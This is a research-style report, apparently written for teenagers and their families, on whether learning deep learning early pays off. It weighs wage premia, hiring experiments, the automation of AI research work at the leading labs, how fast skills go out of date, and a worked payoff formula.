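On the median American software developer's salary of $135,980, a premium of 6 to 9 percent is worth about $8,000 to $12,500 a year. The gain from learning deep learning could be larger, because the skill may lead to a better-paid occupation or a firm that pays everyone more. Koll and colleagues deliberately exclude both effects. For new skills of all kinds, the premium falls from about 6.5 to 4.3 percent once they compare jobs within the same firm, which shows that firms asking for new skills also tend to pay well.

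The gain for a beginner could also be smaller, because Koll and colleagues don't adjust for the experience an advertisement asks for. Westby and colleagues' counts show that, within one firm, software jobs that require AI skills are more likely to be senior. Senior jobs pay more anyway, so some of the 6 to 9 percent is probably a premium for experience.

Advertised salaries add another problem, because many employers give a range and researchers use its midpoint. An employer who advertises $100,000 to $200,000 may pay most new hires $120,000. Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, studied 6.9 million advertisements from publicly listed Chinese companies. He found a premium of 26 to 44 percent for AI and machine learning skills, but only 1.1 percent when he compared jobs with equally wide salary ranges. That adjustment may go too far if employers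 use wide ranges mainly for senior jobs, and another of his methods gives 17 to 18 percent. Koll and colleagues repeated their analysis on advertisements that state an exact salary. Their strictest estimate for all new skills fell from about 2.3 to 1.4 percent, so salary ranges probably account for only part of the American premium.

### A hiring experiment

An experiment can get closer to cause and effect because it assigns skills to candidates at random. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked which candidate they would interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points across three occupations. If recruiters ignored AI skills, each candidate would have a 50 percent chance. Software engineers had about a 60 percent chance if they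 simply claimed AI skills and about 72 percent if they had an online certificate from LinkedIn.

Recruiters also let AI skills make up for a weaker education. Listing AI skills roughly doubled the odds of an invitation for a software engineer with a lower qualification, such as a two-year associate degree, who was competing against one with a bachelor's degree. This is the most encouraging result for a teenager who doubts whether a full degree is worth the cost.

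The experiment is weaker evidence about first jobs than it seems. The younger candidates were about 32 and had work experience, so it shows that AI skills help people who already qualify for the job. The skills on the software engineers' CVs ranged from AI-assisted debugging to PyTorch, and the results don't show which of them impressed recruiters. The recruiters also didn't have to hire or pay the candidates they chose.

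Recruiters chose between two CVs, so the experiment also measured an advantage over a rival who lacks the skill, which disappears if both candidates list it. In most of the comparisons, recruiters valued a claim of AI skills without a certificate nearly as much as a certificate, and other applicants can quickly add the same claim to their CVs. A teenager's project that an interviewer can open and ask about should be harder to copy than a line on a CV, although the experiment didn't test this.

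### Early routes into the field

A few teenagers get noticed before they have a degree. The most open route is contributing to open-source software, which anyone may use and change. A fifteen-year-old can propose a change to a public machine learning project, and if the maintainers merge it, employers can read the code and the discussion around it. The number of places isn't fixed, but maintainers have limited time to review strangers' work, and coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code submitted. Agents also make a merged change weaker evidence of what its author can do alone.

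Very few people take part in competitions and research contests. The AI olympiad and the NeurIPS track for high school projects each drew a few hundred entries worldwide.

Neither contest leads directly to a job. A strong result is more likely to help a student get an early internship or a place at a prestigious university. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results suggest that attending such a university gives some protection when firms adopt AI. But students who reach an international olympiad would probably have done well in admissions anyway, so the contest may contribute less to their later careers than it appears to.

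Some university summer programs, such as Penn Engineering's, are open to beginners. A few weeks of teaching can help students learn whether they enjoy the subject and give them a first project, but it doesn't replace the years of experience employers ask for.

Someone who skips the degree depends on the listings that mention none, which made up 23.9 percent of 365 Data Science's sample. The company takes this share as a sign that proof of skill is starting to matter more than academic prestige, especially at small companies. But an employer who mentions no degree may still expect one, or may want five years of experience instead. If 3 percent of listings are entry-level and these omit a degree as often as the rest, only about eight of the 1,157 would be open to a beginner without one. A small company may also hire, without advertising, a talented eighteen-year-old it met through an open-source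 project, and such jobs don't appear in counts of listings.

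## How much deep learning work AI now does itself

Preparing for a career in deep learning makes sense only if people will still do a good part of the work when the learner is ready to start. At the end of 2026, agents do much of the coding and monitoring at leading AI labs, and in one test a model chose experiments more efficiently than experts. People are still better at deciding which problems are worth working on and at telling a real improvement from a lucky result.

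### The tasks in a deep learning job

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running and serving models, analyzing results, and communicating them. OpenAI used these phases to sort its own agents' work in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The table applies a similar breakdown to a network that sorts photographs of plants by species.

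| Task | In the plant project | What AI does of it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding whether a plant sorter is worth building | Little |
| Preparing data | Removing duplicate and mislabeled pictures | Much of it, if a score shows which data help |
| Writing training code | Adapting a network that already recognizes objects | Most of it, with a person checking |
| Watching training runs | Noticing that the loss has stopped falling | Most of it |
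| Choosing experiments | Testing whether more pictures help more than a bigger network | As much as an expert, if there is a clear score |
| Reading results | Deciding whether 91 percent accuracy really beats 90 | Some, less reliably than strong researchers |
| Serving models | Answering thousands of phone users at once | A minority without help |

### Agents inside the laboratories

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimates the share of research tasks from OpenAI staff that agents completed unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that success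 depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Monitoring a training run is probably easier than writing serving code, because a failing run shows visible signs, such as a sudden jump in the loss. Serving code has to be correct, fast and cheap to run on many machines at once, and some of its faults appear only under heavy use.

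OpenAI estimated these success rates by having a separate AI classifier judge from the available evidence whether each task had succeeded. It described this method in September and has since updated it. The company grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted tasks were probably vaguer, and agents tend to do worse on vague tasks.

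OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23 to 46 percent could also partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If agents had consistently succeeded at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, easy tasks would have had to grow from 26 to 72 percent of the total to explain the whole rise. A shift that large is unlikely. OpenAI's September report found that staff were delegating increasingly complex work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

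A 46 percent success rate saves less than 46 percent of a researcher's time, because someone has to check the results. If a researcher has 100 tasks that each take three hours by hand, doing them all takes 300 hours. Giving them to agents and spending half an hour checking each result takes 50 hours, and redoing the 54 failures by hand takes another 162. The total is 212 hours, a saving of 29 percent. This assumes that the researcher can always tell successes from failures, which takes knowledge that beginners lack.

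OpenAI's staff still find the agents worth a lot of money. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, more than four times what a median American software developer earns in a working day, though the agents presumably cost OpenAI less than that. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, eleven times as much as before.

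Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated in more than 90 percent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the level of automation. The figure could easily be too high, because Anthropic sells Claude and used it as the judge.

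METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to help from AI. The estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check the conclusion.

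### Choosing experiments

Training a model takes expensive computing time, so a researcher who picks better experiments can get the same result for much less. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from coding. A model proposed each experiment in words, and a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Human experts worked under the same conditions. The eight tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each allowed 40 hours on one high-end chip.

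The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

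On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 and its successor Opus 5.0 had 1.12. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months, and that rate shows no sign of increasing. Models are getting much faster at reaching results that an expert could reach, but are improving more slowly at going beyond them.

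Jaffe and Sherburn gave every task a clear, quick score, which real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts also had the score when they worked, so the comparison understates how well the model did.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI labeler sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that people are still better at inventing. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as the better models' submissions did.

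### Reading results and choosing problems

If three identical plant networks reach 89.4, 90.1 and 90.6 percent accuracy by chance, a new version that reaches 90.5 percent is not evidence of an improvement. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. A careful teenager can learn this habit by training small networks on a home computer, though developers could probably train AI models to do it too.

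Models are also getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and compared their errors with those of a naive guess that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the naive guess's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

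In the four tasks without a score, models also had to devise their own measure of progress. The two models that Jaffe and Sherburn tried this way built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data was like and chose public datasets to match.

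People still have an advantage in choosing what to study. Research from Anthropic's Fellows Program, published in August, used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test how well people and models could pick the better one. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answer 77 percent of the time and models 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature as of 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison may be too harsh because it penalizes good ideas that nobody published.

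A test in political science gave a similar result. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better research questions.

People's advantage over AI in coming up with ideas may be shrinking. When OpenAI staff discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said the company's agent Codex helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released only a few months later. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

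### Targets for an automated researcher

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" is generous, since according to the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

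Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by a few months after March 2028. Both companies profit if investors believe such dates, but their leaders have also asked for slower progress, which suggests the dates are not only marketing. Anthropic's chief executive has called for coordination on slowing frontier development, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wants a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If governments or companies agreed to slow down, the targets would be pushed back.

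There is little evidence on whether the laboratories still hire beginners. OpenAI partly attributed a 77 percent rise in its safety and alignment work between January and September to new hires, but this doesn't show how experienced they were. In its survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. The question was hypothetical and didn't specify which colleagues they would lose. Still, a team that values agents this highly has less reason to take on a newcomer who needs months of supervision.

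### Whether judgement stays scarce

This evidence may mean that AI is automating deep learning work in the same order as ordinary programming, first routine code and well-specified tasks, and now design. The strongest support is the progress in choosing experiments, because many people counted that skill as judgement and models went from far below expert level to above it in about a year. The low success rate on serving code doesn't fit as well, since that is engineering with a fairly clear goal.

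The other reading is that judgement and checking will stay scarce and become more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that agents can speed up and 10 on choosing problems and checking results. If agents cut the 30 hours to 6, choosing and checking grow from a quarter of the job to more than 60 percent. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. People who are good at those tasks could then earn more, but a laboratory might need fewer of them, because each could direct far more work and computing power limits how many experiments the laboratory can run.

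The first reading has better support for work with a clear score, which includes most of what a beginner would be hired to do. The second reading describes the rest of the work as it is now, but it offers a teenager less than it seems to, because people usually develop judgement by doing the simpler tasks. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix failed experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. A newcomer there has fewer chances to learn from a person why an experiment went wrong.

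However, agents make judgement easier to practice alone. Like the TasteVal experts, a student can now propose an experiment, let an agent code it and decide what the result means. The 40 hours of chip time cost about $100 at the study's rate of $2.50 an hour, and experiments on small networks cost far less.

The best test by 2028 would be a repeat of TasteVal that withholds the score from both models and experts. If the models still win, AI is taking over judgement on messy problems as well as coding, and a teenager shouldn't count on that judgement for a long career. If the experts win clearly, and models still trail experienced researchers at comparing proposals, the second reading will look much stronger. It would also help to know how many people the laboratories hire with less than three years' experience. If that number falls toward zero while experts keep their advantage, judgement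 will be valuable but beginners will have few paid ways to acquire it.

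## What learning computing early has been worth

Someone who starts programming at fifteen may have much the same skills at 22 as someone who starts in the first year of a degree. An early start is worth only what it adds over a later one, such as a better-informed choice of degree or a portfolio that wins an internship. No study seems to have followed people who were equally skilled at 22 but began at different ages, so the evidence is indirect.

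### Why early starters look better off than they should

Teenagers who program in their spare time are more likely than others to enjoy mathematics, own a decent computer and know an adult who works in the field, so many of them would have done well anyway. Suppose early starters earn $100,000 on average at thirty and other graduates earn $70,000. If the early starters would have earned $90,000 without the early start, it accounts for only $10,000 of the $30,000 gap. Researchers can adjust for school grades and parents' education, but curiosity is much harder to adjust for.

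Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings*, show how large this error can be. In 2006, 286 students at a Californian community college entered a lottery for free refurbished computers, and 141 won. By the end of their second year, two-thirds of the winners rated their computer skills highly, compared with half of the other students. But over seven years the winners earned about $5,400 less in present value, where average earnings were about $61,400. Chance could easily explain that difference, as the confidence interval runs from roughly $20,600 less to $9,800 more.

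Fairlie and Bahr then compared people with and without a home computer in a government survey. Among adults under 35, computer owners earned $700 to $1,700 more per quarter than otherwise similar people. Even $700 a quarter comes to about $16,500 over seven years in present value, well above the top of the lottery's range. Some lottery losers already owned a computer, which would shrink the measured gain, but most of the survey gap probably reflects who buys computers. The students were 25 on average and weren't learning to program, so the lottery isn't direct evidence about teenage programmers, but it does show that a plain comparison like the survey's can find a large gain where an experiment finds none.

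Surveys of school pupils have the same weakness. *In-school and/or out-of-school computer science learning influence on CS career interests* (2023), which uses a survey of 4,116 American pupils, found that interest in a computing career was more strongly linked to computing outside school than to classes alone. But pupils who join a coding club probably liked computing already.

### Computer science courses in Maryland

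Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2024), in *Computer Science for All?*, got around this problem by studying teenagers who happened to get the chance to learn computing. Maryland's high schools added rigorous computer science courses at different times, so some students were already enrolled when a course appeared and couldn't have chosen the school for it. The researchers compared them with older students who had left the same school before the course arrived, then compared that difference with the change over the same years at schools that had not yet added one. The sample covers 50,507 students at 58 schools, who were poorer on average than Maryland students overall.

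When a high school added a computer science course, the share of students who took one rose by 6.2 percentage points. Taking a course raised a student's chance of choosing computer science as a first-year college major by 10.2 points, from a base below 2 percent. It raised the chance of finishing a computer science degree on time by 5.5 points, from a base of 0.4 percent. The courses had no clear effect on whether students finished high school, went to college or got a degree in any subject.

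A plain comparison put the gain in first-year majors at 6.5 points, less than the 10.2 from the more careful method. Liu and colleagues suggest that students who took a course because it had just appeared were unusually strong in mathematics and so more likely to continue in computing, though their method may also have biased the 10.2-point estimate upward.

Most of the new first-year majors would otherwise have chosen another scientific or technical subject. In 2022 the median American computing job paid $100,530, while the median for all scientific and technical jobs was $97,980, so someone who switches from engineering to computer science may earn little more.

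The study's results on pay are harder to interpret. Students who were at a school when it added a course earned about 8 percent more at 24 and were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a job. These are averages for everyone at the school, including the large majority who never took the course. Of every 1,000 such students, about 62 more took a course and three or four more earned a computer science degree. For those 62 alone to raise the average by 8 percent, their pay would have had to more than double. Schools that add computer science may also be improving in other ways, or chance may have inflated the figure. Liu and colleagues' estimate of the effect on the course-takers' own pay was positive but too imprecise to rely on.

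The pay records leave out federal employees, the self-employed and people who work outside Maryland, so a graduate who moved to California for a software job would appear to have no job. The timing was also unusually good, because the first students in the study to get a new course turned 24 in about 2021, when technology firms were hiring heavily and ChatGPT didn't exist.

A similar study, *Can Educational Policy Influence Major Choices in Higher Education* (Sendzik, Erdmann and Helbig, 2025), found mixed results. It used differences between Germany's 16 states in compulsory lessons for pupils up to about 16, covering the school-leaving classes of 1995 to 2018. Introducing compulsory computer science raised the share of new university students who chose the subject by 0.3 percentage points, but each additional weekly hour lowered it by 0.2 points. The negative result came mainly from one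 state, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, which required five or six hours and may not have had enough trained teachers.

The German pupils had to take the class, while the Maryland students chose it, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a course at sixteen mainly helps students already inclined toward the subject discover that they like it. A teenager can get that benefit from a few months of serious effort, whether or not anyone will pay for the code they learn to write.

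### How quickly technical skills age

Someone who learns a tool at fifteen has to wait about seven years to use it in a graduate job. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how much employers' demands changed over a somewhat longer period by comparing online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2019 and it was absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. They counted a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2007 and it was absent or at least five times rarer in 2019.

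In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in fields such as education and law. Python was among the fastest-growing skills. Only about 16 percent of the 2007 computing advertisements had asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once the usual tool for web animation. New skills appeared much faster than old ones became obsolete, so a programmer's main problem was keeping up. This partly helps beginners, because technical jobs that required twelve years' experience asked for new skills about as often as entry-level ones did, and veterans had to learn the new tools too.

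Deming and Noray explain the effect on pay with a simple model in which workers learn every year while some of what they know goes out of date.

pay in year t = wage rate × (skill from school + (t − 1) × yearly learning) × (1 − obsolescence rate)^(t − 1)

Suppose two graduates each leave college with 10 units of skill and learn one more each year. One works in a field where 5 percent of the job's tasks change each year, and the other in a field where 2 percent do.

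| Field | Pay in year 1 | Pay in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | $90,000 | $108,000 |
| Slow-changing | $60,000 | $95,000 |

The first graduate's pay never falls, but the lead shrinks from 50 percent to about 13 percent. Real earnings follow a similar but gentler pattern. American computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, and 33 percent more by age 50. For people with other degrees who worked in computing or engineering jobs, the advantage fell from about 40 percent to 20 percent within a decade.

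Outdated skills may not explain the whole decline. Deming and Noray found that people who did better on an aptitude test were more likely to work in technical jobs at 24 but no more likely to by 40. If the most able people leave, for example to become managers, average pay in technical jobs will grow more slowly even if nobody's skills have become outdated. The pay data also cover younger and older workers in the same years, 2009 to 2017, so the 50-year-olds had studied the computing of the 1980s. The study predates coding agents, which could make skills become outdated faster than they did between 2007 and 2019.

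### Learning with an AI tool at hand

Most people who started programming at fifteen before 2022 had to write their own code, while today's beginners can ask AI for the answer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how this affects learning in a randomized trial. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers, who had used Python at least weekly for a year, learned Trio, a library that lets a program handle several jobs at once. Half of them had an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

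The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. On the quiz, they scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, according to Engineer's Codex, a blog on software engineering. That is about 15 percent of the total, though reports often give the gap as 17 percent. The typical AI user did worse than roughly three-quarters of the people who had worked without AI. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill of finding and fixing faults, which a person needs to check an agent's code.

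How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But participants chose how to use it, so those who handed over the coding may have been less interested to begin with. The trial was also small, and the participants were adults who could already program. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we can't tell whether the AI group would have caught up within a month.

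Interviews suggest that many beginners know about the problem. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 13 interns and junior developers interviewed in Brazil decided whether to use AI mainly based on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". This is a sensible rule, but a beginner doesn't yet know how to do much. The paper describes a "formative paradox", in which learning with AI tends to be shallow, which makes it harder to build the judgement that employers now want. It also cites interviews in which developers aged 16 to 25 estimated that AI supported 70 to 80 percent of their programming.

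The South Korean students and recent graduates Yu and Moon interviewed were also losing what the researchers call productive struggle. The term comes from research in which people who first tried and failed to solve an unfamiliar problem understood it better after instruction than people who were taught the method straight away. AI was so normal in the students' university classes that individual students had little choice about using it. Yu and Moon also cite a study of novice programmers in which those who struggled despite having AI often thought they had done better than they had, much like the experienced developers in METR's first trial.

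Both sets of interviews are small, but they fit the trial's result. They suggest that a fifteen-year-old has an advantage over a university student or an intern, because a hobby project has no deadline or grade. A teenager can spend an evening on a bug that an agent would fix in a minute.

### What lasts and what dates

Knowledge of specific tools goes out of date fastest. Research cited by Deming and Noray found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, but programmers' pay held up because they soon learned other tools. A teenager who learns PyTorch will probably have to replace it at some point, but the second tool is usually easier to learn than the first.

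The evidence for learning mathematics is stronger than the evidence for any programming skill. *How High School Computer Science Courses Affect College Majors and Early-Career Earnings* (Liu, Conrad and Blazar, 2026), a short brief on the Maryland study, cites research in which advanced mathematics at school raised women's later earnings by almost 30 percent, and another study in which compulsory school mathematics raised the earnings of Black students. These gains may not apply to every student, and they date from before AI could do the mathematics itself. Deming and Noray also found that computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields increased their pay advantage as they got older. These graduates may have learned something general, such as how to reason with numbers, or they may have been more able to begin with.

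There seems to be no comparable evidence on debugging or designing experiments. The argument for learning them is that both involve guessing why something happened and finding an easy test that could prove the guess wrong, which doesn't depend on a particular tool. That argument is weaker than two years ago, because AI models now choose experiments as efficiently as experts when there is a clear score to aim for.

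### Fewer students and a possible shortage

The number of American states that require every high school to offer computer science rose from four in 2017 to thirty in 2023, and eight require students to take it. But Ganelin and Dee (2025) report that 40 percent of public high schools still don't offer a basic course, and that only 6 percent of students take one in a given year. Even as states have added these requirements, entries for the Advanced Placement exam and university enrollment in computer science have begun to fall.

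The Associated Press's *Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market* (2026) describes colleges adding training in AI tools and trying out internships with particular businesses. The employers hiring their graduates are increasingly small firms that want help working out how to use AI. After hundreds of mostly unanswered applications, one student got his first job at a civil engineering firm because he had worked on an AI search tool in a group project.

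If the boom in enrollment explains part of the high unemployment among recent computing graduates, smaller classes should ease it. That would take about four years, because students who chose another subject in 2025 would have graduated in 2029. Suppose that 90,000 graduates a year, about the American number in 2022, compete for 60,000 junior jobs, and two in three get one. If enrollment falls by 20 percent, 72,000 graduates compete for the same jobs and five in six get one. Pay might barely rise, since there are still more applicants than jobs. But if AI agents also cut the number of junior jobs by 20 percent, to 48,000, only two in three graduates get one, as before.

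Smaller classes would affect experienced programmers' pay even less at first. A 20 percent fall in graduates means 18,000 fewer people a year, or about 1 percent of the country's 1.7 million software developers. A shortage of senior people could build up over a decade if firms also keep training few juniors. Firms might then pay experienced programmers more and start hiring beginners again to train as their successors. They could also rehire people who trained during the boom and now do other work, or give more work to AI agents.

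Pay and enrollment usually follow a pattern economists call a cobweb. High pay attracts students, who graduate together several years later and push pay down, which discourages the next students. Those who enroll while the subject is unpopular gain the most. Today's fifteen-year-olds will choose a degree in about 2029, as the first of the smaller classes looks for work. If those graduates do well, many other students will notice at the same time.

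## A worked estimate for a fifteen-year-old

One formula combines the four parts of the payoff and shows how much each piece of evidence matters. Some inputs come from official statistics and others are guesses, so the results are illustrations. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate.

### The formula

payoff today = p × g × (1 + x + x² + … + x⁹) ÷ (1 + r)⁷, where x = s ÷ (1 + r)

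- p is the chance that the teenager ends up in a job that uses the skill.
- g is the extra pay in the first year of work, over what the same person would otherwise have earned.
- s is the share of that gain that survives from one year to the next.
- r is the discount rate, which makes a dollar worth less today the longer someone has to wait for it.
- 7 is the number of years until work starts, for someone who takes a four-year degree and starts in 2033.

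The sum in brackets covers ten years of work. The formula leaves out the cost of learning.

The base case uses p = 0.5, g = $30,000, s = 0.9 and r = 0.04. Then x is 0.9 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.865, and the ten terms in the brackets add up to 5.68. To someone about to start work, ten years of shrinking gains are therefore worth 5.68 times the first year's gain, or about $170,000. Dividing by 1.04⁷ (1.316) gives the value seven years earlier, about $129,000. Half of these teenagers never get such a job, so the average payoff is about $65,000.

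| Scenario | p | g | s | Payoff today, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.5 | $30,000 | 0.9 | $65,000 |
| Entry falls 40 percent | 0.3 | $30,000 | 0.9 | $39,000 |
| Entry falls and the gain fades fast | 0.3 | $30,000 | 0.6 | $16,000 |
| Entry falls but the gain doubles | 0.3 | $60,000 | 0.9 | $78,000 |

The 40 percent fall in entry reduces the payoff by 40 percent. A shorter useful life reduces it more because the loss compounds. In the tenth year of work, the yearly gain is about $11,600 with s at 0.9 but only about $300 with s at 0.6. If hiring held up but the gain faded faster, the payoff would fall 59 percent, from $65,000 to $27,000.

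A higher gain, g, can make up for fewer jobs. After a 40 percent fall in entry, g would have to rise from $30,000 to $50,000 to bring the payoff back to $65,000.

### Whether $30,000 is a reasonable gain

The $85,000 gap between the median developer and the median American worker is much too large to use for g, so young graduates are a better comparison. In the New York Fed's figures, computer science graduates earn $29,000 more than the typical major early in their careers. Catherine Morris, of Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, gives median earnings of $56,000 for early-career graduates in 2021–23, which would make the gap $31,000, though the years don't match. *Despite the constant 'job apocalypse' warnings* (Fore, 2026) reports that computer science graduates in the class of 2026 are on track to earn about $81,000 straight out of college. So computer science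 graduates' average lead over other majors is close to $30,000.

How much one person gains from learning to program depends on what they would have done instead. Mathematicians and statisticians earned a median of $105,720 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about $30,000 less than developers. But the Bureau's *Fastest growing occupations* lists physician assistants at $135,880, only $100 less than developers. Someone who would have done equally well as a physician assistant earns almost nothing extra by programming.

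The gain is also smaller for someone who would have found a technical job anyway. The Census Bureau's *STEM Majors Earned More Than Other STEM Workers* (2021) found that college graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs earned an average of $101,100 if they had majored in one of those fields and $87,600 if they hadn't. Setting g to the difference, $13,500, lowers the base-case payoff to about $29,000.

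A similar calculation applies to someone who already plans to become a programmer and is deciding whether to add deep learning. If g is the yearly premium for skills in building AI, $8,000 to $12,500, the extra payoff is roughly $17,000 to $27,000. This assumes that jobs using deep learning are as easy to get as other programming jobs, which isn't true for beginners.

The gap can also change quickly. North Carolina's computing graduates in the class of 2023 earned 22 percent less after graduation than the class before them, according to the state's commerce department. If the national median for young computer science graduates fell by as much, from $87,000 to about $68,000, and other graduates' pay stayed at $58,000, the gain would shrink by two-thirds. The North Carolina figure probably overstates the risk to g, because it includes part-time workers and so partly reflects graduates who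 couldn't find full-time work.

The last scenario is optimistic. By the same arithmetic, a gain of $60,000 would require young computer science graduates to earn about $118,000 while everyone else's pay stayed the same. Nothing in the pay data so far suggests a rise that large for beginners.

### The chance of getting a job

A chance of 0.5 fits a teenager who is already set on a computing degree. According to the Census Bureau, about half of the Americans who had majored in engineering, or in computing, mathematics and statistics, worked in a technical occupation in 2012. That figure is old, counts technical jobs that may not involve programming, and leaves out people who lost interest before finishing a degree. If half of the fifteen-year-olds who start programming go on to a computing degree, and half of those get a job that uses it, p is 0.25 and the payoff is about $32,000.

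The 40 percent fall in hiring in the table is Raymond and Dillon's estimate for junior software engineers at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. Applying it to the whole job market gives a pessimistic estimate of the effect of the tools they studied, since only 62 percent of the firms in their sample had Copilot by mid-2025. If those firms cut junior hiring by 40 percent and the others didn't cut at all, hiring would fall by about 25 percent and the payoff would be about $49,000. But agents are more capable than the Copilot of 2023, so 40 percent could be the better guess for 2033.

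Official projections for the next decade are much more cheerful.

| Occupation | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6 percent | $120,230 |
| Computer and information research scientists | +21.8 percent | $140,300 |
| Software developers | +10.2 percent | $135,980 |
| Computer programmers | −7.3 percent | $100,390 |
| All occupations | +3.5 percent | $50,980 |

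Data science is growing fast, but it will add only about 95,000 jobs over the decade. Developers will have about 95,300 openings every year, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's figures. Research scientists will gain only 8,400 jobs in ten years.

The forecasts also change. For the decade from 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expected 15.8 percent more developers, or 267,700 extra jobs. In its new projections, published in August, it expects 174,700. The forecast for data scientists rose slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of the changes rather than the exact values. It also says the Bureau is generally conservative in adjusting for new technology, making adjustments when, for example, there is convincing evidence of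 a long-term change. If AI is changing programming faster than past data can show, the projection for developers will be too high.

Even so, the growth rate matters less to a beginner than whether firms replace the people who leave. About 82 percent of the expected developer openings come from people retiring or changing occupation, and the other 17,470 a year come from growth. If growth stopped, openings would fall by 18 percent. For openings to fall by 40 percent while people kept leaving at the same rate, the number of developers would have to shrink by about 12 percent over the decade.

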